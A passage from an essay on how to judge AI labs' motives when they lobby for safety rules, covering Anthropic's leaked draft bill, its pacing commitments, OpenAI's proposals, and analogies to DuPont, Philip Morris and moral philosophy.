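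Suppose the delay also makes the lab famous for its caution and brings in $120 million from nervous customers. Perhaps 70% of the labs that care about safety would delay, but so would the half of the other labs that foresaw the publicity. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.4, so the observer should be only 58% confident that the lab cares about safety, even though the lab can truthfully say it gave up $100 million in sales.

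A lab's sacrifice is evidence about its motives only to the extent that the lab expected, when it decided, to lose more than it gained. If a lab expected applause and got a boycott, its losses show little about its motives, even if they are large.

Rewards for caution partly undermine themselves. If customers pay more because they admire the lab's sincerity, they will stop once they decide that every lab delays for publicity. The $120 million then disappears, and only labs that care about safety still have a reason to delay. But customers who don't care about sincerity, such as a bank that wants a reliable model, will pay for caution whatever the lab's reasons are.

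Private conduct avoids some of this difficulty, because a lab can't build its reputation on something the public doesn't know about. In October 2026, outsiders got an unusual look at what Anthropic was asking for in private.

### The bill that leaked

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic's representatives had been showing to congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the draft contained proposals the company had advocated since June and called them "sensible policies".

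Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

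According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to make its case to a federal court. Independent evaluators would check the labs and report any imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. A lab could pay its own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not laws on child safety or civil rights.

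Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Both bills would require outside evaluators and override SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that Anthropic's draft has no standards or licences for evaluators, who could certify themselves. The Commerce Department could never set such standards later, or define what makes a model safe. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim does think its rules on labs' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research improve on the FRONTIER Act's.

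Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft bill made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it would require a court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the lab, its users and the public, without requiring it to consider the harm of not blocking the model. He thought the bill would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than it already is.

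*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply that Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave critics within days. Cimino wrote that the draft put Anthropic's June proposals into legislative language for a few offices that had asked to see them, and left out newer ideas such as pacing. He said preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and promised to revise the draft to make clear that states could still regulate evaluators' standards and a lab's ability to shut down its models. He wanted a blocking power that the government could use in an emergency but could not easily abuse. He said the damage threshold came from California law, and that it was probably time to reconsider it.

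Mowshowitz replied that the government must be able to stop a dangerous model before arguing about it in court, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone.

Cimino's point about the threshold is weaker than it sounds. SB 53 uses the figures of $1 billion and 50 people to define the risks a large lab has to plan for and report on, so a high threshold means labs have fewer risks to write about. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show that harm on that scale was imminent before it could stop a model, so it would be unable to prevent a disaster that might kill 40 people.

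Even a lab that cared only about safety might want a court involved in its disputes with the White House, given how the government has treated Anthropic. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February. In June the government applied export controls to Anthropic's two strongest models, Mythos and Fable 5, and Anthropic had to suspend both, according to *concerning macrostrategic implications of fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw of this kind was no reason for "recalling a commercial model" that hundreds of millions of people could use, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

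But fear of the White House doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves, or why the judge should weigh only one kind of harm. A judge who weighed both kinds could still stop a vindictive official.

The draft is also stronger evidence than Amodei's essays because Anthropic didn't write it for the public. In June Amodei had publicly asked for a federal agency that could block releases, but the company's lobbyists were privately offering Congress something much weaker. Cimino attributes the difference to some members' reluctance to pass any bill that doesn't also limit regulation. That may be true, but people who expect to compromise usually open by asking for more than they hope to get. The draft probably shows that Anthropic gave much weight to protecting itself from the government. Its promise to revise the draft shows less, because by then refusing would have damaged its reputation.

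### Two lists of nine

Calvin wasn't satisfied with Cimino's answer and listed nine things Anthropic had done that he found hard to reconcile with its image. Amodei replied on X on 21 October with nine decisions from the previous year that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. He also wrote that a "race to the top", in which a careful lab raises standards for the whole industry, works only if that lab is at the frontier (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). Mowshowitz (2026) sets out both lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

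| Calvin's list | Innocent explanation | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Built a team to design its own chips | Any lab needs chips | Almost nothing |
| Made deals for $500 billion of computing power | A careful lab must stay at the frontier to influence others | That it means to stay in front, but not why |
| Claude, its model, "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | The same tools can speed up safety research | Some willingness to run a risk it warns about |
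| Spent heavily on computing to speed up AI research | The same | The same |
| Dropped its promise to slow down or stop alone | Stopping alone may achieve little | That the earlier promise was weaker than it looked |
| Wrote a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on using models internally | Rules need to be flexible while knowledge is changing | Reluctance to be bound, for good or bad reasons |
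| Told Congress that hacking incidents involving Claude were due to "misconfiguration", then retreated | An honest mistake | Little, unless it happens repeatedly |
| Commented that "you can't do safety from second place" | Amodei has said much the same for years | Little that was new |
| Circulated the draft bill | Fear of government abuse, and bargaining | Considerable weight on self-protection |

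| Amodei's list | Selfish explanation | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Helped to pass SB 53 and other state laws | It already did most of what SB 53 requires | Some willingness to take political risks |
| Put very strict biological safeguards on its models | A biological attack using Claude would ruin it | A good deal, if rivals are less strict |
| Held back Mythos from February to June | Publicity, and fear of lawsuits | A good deal, because it lost time at the front |
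| Publicly asked for a power to block dangerous models | The request itself was cheap | Little, given the later draft |
| Refused the Pentagon's terms | Some staff and customers admired the refusal | A limit it would not cross for that customer |
| Supported export controls on chips | They hold back Chinese competitors | Little |
| Refused to sell to companies under Chinese control | It would please Washington, and make copying its models harder | Some willingness to lose sales |
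| Published long risk reports and system cards | They build trust, and the law requires some of them | A little |
| Gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | Goodwill shortly before it sold shares to the public | Generosity, more than concern about AI |

Amodei said the first four items on Calvin's list were ordinary business that took place before he asked for a slowdown. He defended the fifth and sixth as necessary flexibility and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three better.

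Apart from the draft bill, the dropped promise reveals the most about motive of Calvin's nine. It was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules about the safeguards it needs before it develops stronger models. A promise to stop requires no sacrifice until the company has to keep it. Anthropic dropped this one in February 2026, the month when, by Amodei's account, it first had models as strong as Mythos. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A sincere lab could accept that argument, but the argument would have been just as good when Anthropic made the promise.

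The biological safeguards on Amodei's list are better evidence than they first appear. Amodei says they are strict enough that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. A biological attack would ruin those competitors too, so if they considered the same danger and chose looser limits, fear of ruin alone probably doesn't explain Anthropic's choice. However, most of the evidence for this comparison comes from Amodei.

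While it held back Mythos, Anthropic let a small group of partners use the model for cyber defence. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote. By October, according to Anthropic, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 could nearly match Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The delay was also very good publicity for Anthropic, because it signalled that the company had a model too powerful to sell. But the publicity may have contributed to the government's action in June, and the Effective Altruism Forum post argues that Anthropic invited scrutiny by publicising Mythos's abilities so heavily.

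Anthropic lost more than a contract when it refused the Pentagon's terms. Axios's *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes a company growing isolated in nearly every major policy fight. Anthropic may not have foreseen all of this when it refused, so the full loss overstates what it was knowingly willing to lose. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders care about something besides revenue. But it was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, so it is only indirect evidence that they ask for testing laws because they fear a catastrophe.

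People also disagree about Anthropic's record on state legislation. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses it of lobbying to kill or weaken regulation that employees of all the major labs had publicly supported. Both could be right, since Anthropic supported SB 53 but had asked for changes to SB 1047 the year before.

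Amodei wrote that his list far outweighs Calvin's, but admitted that a critic could invent an ulterior motive for every item on his own list. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial and sees no nefarious schemes, but thinks that in several cases other considerations compelled Anthropic to act as it did.

Comparing the totals doesn't settle much, because each man chose his own examples and a lab with mixed motives would supply examples for both lists. A purely greedy lab would probably not have annoyed its customers with such strict safeguards and lost the federal government's business, but one that always put safety first would probably not have written that draft bill.

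### Slowing down without asking for anything

David Sacks suggested a simpler test in September. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, Sacks had told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that they are the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is "for you to agree not to build it". He also told them to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability.

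This challenge is clever because it removes the part of the labs' request that might make them money, but still lets them have a slowdown if they want one for its own sake.

The usual reply is that a lab slowing down alone may lose a great deal and achieve very little. Suppose three labs are 10, 11 and 12 months away from building a dangerous model. If the first lab stops, it gives up its lead and perhaps its business, and the model arrives one month later. A sincere lab might refuse to make that sacrifice, just as a greedy one would.

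The reply is weaker against Sacks than against someone who challenges a single lab, because Sacks was addressing two. If the first two labs both stopped, the world would get two months. But agreeing to stop would risk an antitrust case, which is why they wanted the exemption. American companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a planned agreement, so the labs could find out whether Sacks was right that they don't need an exemption.

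A lab that slows down alone might also persuade others to follow. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China". A pause by one lab could send its rivals a similar signal, though it would be very expensive for the lab if they ignored it.

Anthropic has since taken a few steps alone. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to admit the outside evaluators he wanted in every frontier lab. He announced two more steps on 30 November, in the second pacing essay. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the main one. Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable for 14 days after training it. Amodei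 called this an experiment and a "first small step". Anthropic had also delayed the main training of its next model, and the delay made the headline of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says that delay lasted at least six weeks, from November to January. He also notes, citing Reuters, that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic has adopted between a sixth and a quarter of the wait it recommends for everyone.

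Häggström calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. He imagines six more generations of Claude before AI becomes extremely powerful, which would mean only 84 days of waiting in total.

The wait is also a weak signal because Anthropic gives up little, since it can still sell the new model during those two weeks and use it for other work. The six-week delay may be a bigger sacrifice, but outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

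Neither step seems to have hurt the company with investors. Parekh reports that the company's shares were up about 8% on the news in early trading, at $98.85. On paper, that rise adds about $1.8 billion to the value of each co-founder's roughly 240 million shares. The price may have risen for other reasons, and Amodei could not have counted on the rise. But if investors did like the announcement, the sacrifice paid for itself.

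Anthropic's offer to give evaluators access is more useful than either, because evaluators could check whether it keeps its other promises. Karpf doubts that they would be independent. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because the government requires it, whereas Anthropic would be inviting its evaluators in. An evaluator who earns a fifth of what the engineer at the next desk earns will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company's books before Enron collapsed.

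Karpf accepts that Amodei means what he writes, which he can't say of Altman or Musk. But he thinks Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

The share sale is poor evidence for this, because someone who wanted to get rich would sell shares, and so would someone who believed that a careful lab must stay at the frontier and needed money to do it. Karpf's prediction is more useful because events can test it. The dropped promise and the draft bill fit it well. Karpf may be right that commerce usually comes first at Anthropic, but the refusal to give in to the Pentagon doesn't fit the prediction, since Anthropic kept to its position after doing so had become very expensive.

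### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's record has a similar gap between public and private requests. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. The next month, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published in *Time*, used European Commission documents to show that OpenAI had argued in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same thing. The high-risk label would have brought strict duties on transparency and human oversight. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat such systems as inherently high-risk, though it gave their developers some lighter duties.

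Altman had also said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law. He withdrew the threat within days.

The two requests are consistent if OpenAI thought the danger lay in models much stronger than GPT-3, but together they also spared the products it was then selling. Its conduct once stronger models arrived is a clearer test of its motives. By then OpenAI was opposing SB 1047, and in March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI has since stopped supporting export controls on chips, though controls on Chinese competitors would presumably help it as much as they help Anthropic.

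On 30 November 2026, the day of Amodei's second pacing essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the proposal alongside Amodei's.

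OpenAI's offer depends on other labs agreeing, so OpenAI risked little by making it. The offer is still some evidence of OpenAI's motives, because a lab that secretly wanted to race would risk its rivals accepting and would look bad if it then backed out. If they do accept, OpenAI's behaviour at the first limit will be much better evidence than the proposal.

### Money in the 2026 elections

The labs and their backers also spent money on the 2026 congressional elections. In February, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a super PAC on the other side, supports a single national framework and opposes strict state laws. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's main backers include Brockman and the venture capital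 firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. The group said it had raised $125 million in 2025, more than six times Anthropic's gift.

These figures are from the start of the election year and leave out later donations. The $125 million came from several donors. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation is evidence more about him than about OpenAI.

The spending shows that both sides care who writes the rules, but it doesn't show why they care. Each side paid for the result that serves its commercial interest, and sincere people would have made the same donations. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* argues that conflicting worldviews, as well as competing interests, divide the industry, and that leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI really disagree about how to balance safety against speed.

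The $20 million was not much money for Anthropic, which by August was taking in that much revenue in less than three hours. The political risk was probably more serious, because Anthropic was already in a fight with an administration that disliked strict AI laws.

Brockman helped to fund a campaign against strict state laws and then proposed limits on AI's abilities. These positions can be consistent, because someone can think that fifty sets of state rules would be a nuisance and that one agreement among the labs is essential. But so far he has only proposed the limits, whereas he put money into the campaign.

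### Prices nobody has charged yet

A lab's choices between safety and money give a rough measure of how much it cares about safety. If a lab gives up $200 million for a safety measure, it values the added safety at no less than $200 million minus any gain in reputation. If it refuses to give up $20 billion for an equally useful measure, it values that safety at less than $20 billion. The most it would give up is somewhere between those bounds, and outsiders can't narrow the range until the lab faces a choice within it.

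A lab's spending on safety depends on its beliefs as well as how much it cares, which makes its motives harder to infer. Suppose a delay would cost $100 million. One lab would pay $50 billion to prevent a particular disaster, but thinks the delay has only a 0.1% chance of preventing it, so the delay is worth $50 million to it. Another lab would pay only $500 million to prevent the same disaster, but puts the chance at 10%, so the delay is also worth $50 million to it. Neither lab delays, although the first cares a hundred times as much about preventing the disaster.

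So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, argues that people who choose to build something that threatens everyone must do everything in their power to change the circumstances that make them feel they have to. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. Both accuse the company of failing to act on its own beliefs, but they overlook that someone who believes AI can be built safely, as Amodei says he does, will take risks that horrify someone who doesn't. That optimism is also convenient for Amodei, because his company depends on it. His conduct may show that he is too optimistic or that he cares too little, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

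Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI can't be built safely. By stopping, the company would lose nearly everything, including the revenue it needs to pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power. So far Anthropic has given up a few months of sales, a government customer and two weeks of research with each new model. These sacrifices show that it places some value on safety, but they don't show that it would keep its promise to stop, especially since it has already dropped a similar one.

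## If the rule is good, do the advocate's motives matter?

Outsiders may never find out whether Anthropic would keep its promise to stop. A legislator voting on a testing bill could say that she doesn't need to know, because the bill will save the same number of lives whatever its sponsor's motives.

### The paid rescuer

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for her view in *Utilitarianism* (1861). As a utilitarian, he judged acts by how much happiness they produce. He wrote that someone who saves a person from drowning does right, whether the motive is "duty, or the hope of being paid for his trouble". The motive affects only our opinion of the rescuer. Mill thought that 99 percent of our actions come from motives other than duty, and he saw nothing wrong with that as long as the actions don't break a duty.

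Good motives don't excuse bad acts. In Mill's example, a man who betrays a trusting friend is guilty even if he does it to help another friend to whom he owes more. So if a lab's directors sincerely fear a catastrophe, but the law they ask for does nothing except close startups, their fear doesn't make it a better law.

The clergyman J. Llewellyn Davies objected with another example of a rescue. A tyrant's enemy jumps into the sea to escape him, and the tyrant pulls him out in order to torture him. Davies doubted that anyone would call this a morally right action. Mill replied in a footnote that the tyrant's *intention*, meaning what he wills to do, differs from an ordinary rescuer's, because the rescue is only the first step of an act much worse than leaving the man to drown. Mill distinguished intention from motive, which he defined as the feeling that makes someone will an act. "When it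 makes no difference in the act," he wrote, a motive "makes none in the morality".

A lab that supports a good testing law because it hopes to sell more to nervous banks is like the paid rescuer. A lab is more like the tyrant if it supports the same law because the law creates a licensing board, which the lab plans to fill with its former employees and use against its rivals. The legislator can't see this plan, but she can check whether the bill would allow it.

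### Permissible acts with ugly reasons

In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T. M. Scanlon similarly distinguishes whether an act is permissible from what it means. An act's meaning is the significance, for the person who does it and for others, of being willing to do it for the reason they did. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, illustrates the difference with a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture only for the good publicity. Morality requires the tyrant to spare him, but the man would be foolish to feel safe.

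Scanlon connects blame with meaning. Lillehammer (2010) explains in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* that, on this view, blaming someone involves deciding that their reasons have damaged your relationship and changing your attitude to match. A friendship, for example, might become an arrangement of mutual convenience. Legislators who think a lab is greedy can sensibly respond in this way, by passing the good law but no longer treating the lab's staff as trusted advisers.

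Scanlon allows that intentions sometimes affect whether an act is permissible. Someone who hopes to inherit from a rich relative and pretends to care about her health wrongs her by misleading her. Likewise, a lab does wrong if it wins a senator's help with a good rule by letting him believe it has no stake in the result. Asking for the rule isn't wrong just because the lab would make money from it.

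Apart from such cases, Scanlon thinks that a bad reason doesn't make an act impermissible. He argues that people can choose what to do but can't simply choose which considerations to see as reasons. An executive who decides to support a bill can't also decide to be moved by the deaths it would prevent. Lillehammer objects with a case of deliberate humiliation, in which someone who just wants to hurt you tells your friends a true story about your being thrown out of a talent competition. This seems wrong because of its purpose. Lillehammer is probably right about humiliation, but there the purpose is part of what makes the act a humiliation. Asking for a testing law is the same kind of act whether the lab does it for money or to save lives.

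### How a motive changes the act

Steven Sverdlik goes further in *Motive and Rightness* (2011), arguing that a motive can sometimes make the difference between a right act and a wrong one. In one of his examples, which Pendergraft discusses in a review of the book, refusing to shake someone's hand may be acceptable in general but wrong if the reason is racism.

Sverdlik's later paper, *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives*, explains how someone who cares only about consequences could agree. A motive continues to affect an act after it begins, because people keep adjusting what they do to suit their aim. A murderer who wants revenge may leave the victim's wallet behind, while one who wants money takes it.

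Sverdlik's main example is two teenagers who visit their grandmother. One loves playing cards with her, and her visit produces 20 units of happiness between them, compared with 5 if she stays away. The other visits only because she thinks she ought to. She hides her boredom badly, so both are miserable, and the visit produces minus 10 units, compared with 5 if she stays away. A utilitarian should say that the first girl does right by visiting and that the second does wrong, because visiting out of duty makes her and her grandmother unhappy.

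Sverdlik thinks such cases are rare, and he still agrees with Mill about the drowning man. Pendergraft raises two difficulties. If a motive matters only through its effects, an undetectable racist motive that changed nothing would not make an act wrong. And the desire for money seems morally neutral, so it is hard to see how adding it could make an acceptable act wrong. The second difficulty is less serious for lobbying, because a desire for money can change what a lobbyist does. A greedy man throws a rope to a drowning man much as a kind one does, but getting a law passed takes months and involves hundreds of small decisions about wording, any of which the desire for money could influence.

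### What the sponsor will do next

Suppose two more invented labs, Ash and Holly, support the same one-page bill, which requires an outside body to test every model above some level of computing power. Ash's directors want to prevent a disaster, and Holly's want to slow their rivals. A bill that short leaves many details undecided.

When a committee asks for help with the details, Holly's lawyers suggest a flat fee of $10 million per test, which its smaller competitors can barely afford, and an exemption for models already on sale, which include Holly's bestseller. Ash's lawyers have no reason to want either. A senator then proposes that the testers publish every lab's results. Ash accepts this, but Holly's lobbyists call it premature. Three years later, a failed test delays Holly's newest model at a cost of $400 million, and Holly asks Congress to weaken the law. A legislator who had known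 Holly's motive could have predicted most of this. Mill gives the same reason for caring about motives. He says they matter most when they reveal a habit that is likely to lead to useful or harmful actions.

The more complete a bill is, the less its sponsor's motive matters. If the bill sets a fair fee, covers old models and decides who appoints the testers, Holly has few chances left to do harm. It can't withdraw its support after the vote either, though it can lobby for repeal. So a legislator who distrusts a sponsor often does better by adding detail to the bill than by voting against it. But AI changes too quickly for a legislature to settle everything in advance. Somebody has to revise the tests every year, and Holly's lobbyists will try to influence each revision.

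Guessing at motives is also unreliable. Ash's lawyers might propose the same flat fee out of carelessness, and the fee would harm small companies just as much.

### Adam Smith's advice

Adam Smith recommended something similar in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). When merchants and manufacturers propose a new commercial law, he wrote, legislators should examine it "not only with the most scrupulous, but with the most suspicious attention", and take a long time over it. He thought the traders' interests were never exactly the same as the public's. He also thought they understood their own interests better than country landowners understood theirs, and had often persuaded the landowners that what was good for trade was good for everybody.

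Smith tells legislators in this passage to examine traders' proposals carefully, though people sometimes quote it as if he had told them to reject whatever traders propose. Careful examination would be unnecessary if they had already decided to reject the proposals. His advice also applies to investors who ask for a federal law overriding state AI rules, because they are traders too. Similarly, in Yandle's example of bootleggers and Baptists, the bootleggers' support for closing bars on Sundays is no evidence that closing them is a bad idea.

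Smith also argues that traders always want to widen the market, which often suits the public, and to narrow the competition, which never does. By this test almost any safety rule looks suspicious, because it makes starting a company a little harder. Yet Smith wanted to stop banks from issuing very small notes, because he thought such notes let unreliable bankers into the trade. He admitted that this would restrict bankers' liberty, and compared it to requiring builders to put up party walls to stop fire spreading between houses. He evidently thought that some dangers justify a restriction even when it keeps people out of a trade.

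### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the world's largest producer, disputed the evidence, but promised in a 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were a hazard. It looked for substitutes during the 1970s, then cut back the research around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1986 DuPont announced support for international limits and said substitutes could be ready in about five years if there was a market for them.

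DuPont stood to gain from an international limit on CFCs because the substitutes would cost several times as much, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and many companies could make them, while fewer could make the substitutes. An international limit would also bind foreign producers, unlike the 1978 US ban on CFCs in most spray cans. DuPont didn't get the market to itself, though, because its British rival ICI was soon selling the same main CFC substitute for use in refrigerators.

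Governments decided how strict the treaty would be. In 1986 the American industry's lobbying group wanted to limit the growth of CFCs, while US negotiators wanted to eliminate nearly all of them. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. As late as 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too, and within days DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

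The treaty's members then tightened it twice, ending nearly all CFC production in industrial countries by 1996. They set a much later deadline for HCFCs, substitutes that DuPont sold and that damage ozone less. HFCs, another group of substitutes, don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and countries didn't agree to reduce them until 2016. Even so, the treaty is among the most successful environmental agreements ever made. In their 2022 assessment, the UN's scientific advisers expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

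### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

The US Supreme Court ruled in March 2000 that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no authority over tobacco. Most cigarette companies were delighted, but Philip Morris, which sold about half of the country's cigarettes, spent much of the next decade asking Congress to give the FDA that authority. The company and a health group, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, both helped negotiate the bill's wording. President Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act on 22 June 2009. Competitors who had opposed it called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's main brand.

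They had a point, because limits on advertising favor the brand that everybody already knows. The law also required FDA permission for new products but let cigarettes that were on the market by 15 February 2007 stay there. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied Philip Morris's internal documents for *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco* (2005), and concluded that the company also hoped regulation would make it look legitimate and responsible and help it in court.

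The law banned fruit- and candy-flavored cigarettes, which few people smoked, but not menthol cigarettes, which made up more than a quarter of the market. It let the FDA reduce nicotine in cigarettes, but not eliminate it or ban cigarettes altogether.

The FDA got rid of misleading labels such as "light" and "mild", and gained power over ingredients and new products. But a court blocked its graphic warnings in 2012, and it didn't propose a ban on menthol cigarettes until 2022. The government withdrew that proposal in January 2025. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 21% in 2009 to 11.5% in 2021, but it is hard to say how much the law contributed. Smoking had been falling for decades, and a large tax increase in April 2009 and the spread of e-cigarettes probably explain part of the later fall. Philip Morris had backed the law, but in 2015 it joined its old opponents in suing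 the FDA over the approval of label changes, and its parent company later opposed the proposed menthol ban.

DuPont and Philip Morris both asked for rules that would help them, but the ozone treaty did far more good than the 2009 tobacco law. The treaty's members could measure CFC production, and they kept tightening the limits as the evidence improved. DuPont could also make money without CFCs, whereas Philip Morris could not have made much without cigarettes then, and the tobacco law kept them on sale.

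An AI lab can still make money under a testing law by selling models that pass, much as DuPont sold HFCs. If a law stops the lab from building stronger models, it has no such substitute to sell, and it still has to pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power. Legislators should therefore expect labs to be less dependable supporters of a strict limit on the pace of development than of testing.

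### Why people dislike a profitable good deed

The public may struggle to welcome a good rule when its sponsor profits from it. *Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) opens with the case of Daniel Pallotta, whose company raised more than $305 million for charities in nine years. People learned that he earned nearly $400,000 a year, and the resulting criticism ruined the company. Pallotta reported that donations from one yearly event then fell from $71 million to $11 million.

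In their first experiment, people read about a man who volunteers for hours every week at a woman's workplace solely because he wants to win her affection. Some read that she worked at a homeless shelter, and others that she worked at a coffee shop. Readers rated him as less moral when he helped at the shelter (4.75 on a nine-point scale) than at the coffee shop (5.62), even though only the shelter work helped the homeless. But people who read both versions gave him about the same score for each.

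The second experiment is closer to voting on a law. Newman and Cain asked 93 people to imagine they ran either a charity or a company and had to hire a fundraiser. One candidate charged a flat $10,000. The other ran a business that took 5% of what it raised, but it often raised more, even after its fee. People in charge of the charity gave up an average of about $173,000 for their cause to avoid the second candidate, while people in charge of the company gave up about $59,000. A legislator who rejects a good safety law because a lab would profit from it makes the same sort of mistake, and leaves the people it would have protected at risk.

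Newman and Cain think this happens because people compare a profitable good deed with a selfless one, but don't compare plain selfishness with anything better. In their third experiment, a businessman who wants more customers either gives millions to charity or spends the same amount on advertising. He scored 5.70 for the charity and 6.34 for the advertising, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). When the experimenters reminded people that he could have done the other thing, the order reversed, with 6.53 for the charity and 5.49 for the advertising.

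The last experiment used a real company and gave a milder result. Learning that the company profited cancelled the moral credit for its good deed, but did not make it seem less moral than if it had done nothing. The clothing company Gap had promised half of its profits on certain products to fight diseases such as AIDS and malaria. People who read only about the donation gave Gap 7.12 for morality. Those who also read that it kept the other half gave it 5.93, almost the same as the 5.86 it got from people who had read nothing about the campaign, though they liked the company somewhat less than that last group did.

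In *Economic Gains Stimulate Negative Evaluations of Corporate Sustainability Initiatives* (2016), Tamar Makov and George Newman also found that people sometimes thought worse of companies that made money by helping the environment than of companies that made money without helping it.

### Is the dislike deserved?

*Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) defends these reactions, which look irrational. On this account, people reserve praise, trust and status for those who give something up to do good, so anyone who seems to claim these rewards without making a sacrifice looks like a cheat. If that is right, the penalty should disappear when the person admits to the selfish motive.

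Hafenbrädl repeated the volunteering experiment with 798 people and got nearly the original result, 4.63 for the shelter and 5.33 for the coffee shop. Another team had replicated the effect in 2022. In two new versions, the man tells the woman at his interview that he is there only because he wants to date her. His scores were then 5.07 and 5.09, so the penalty for helping the homeless disappeared.

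Another experiment, with 1,195 people, is closer to a lab's position. The owner of a small drug company asks investors for loans. She expects to make $7 million from a new drug and also plans to give it away in poor countries, where it would save thousands of lives. People rated her morality at 6.32 when she mentioned the free drugs but not the profit, 7.45 when she had no charitable plan, and 7.99 when she mentioned both.

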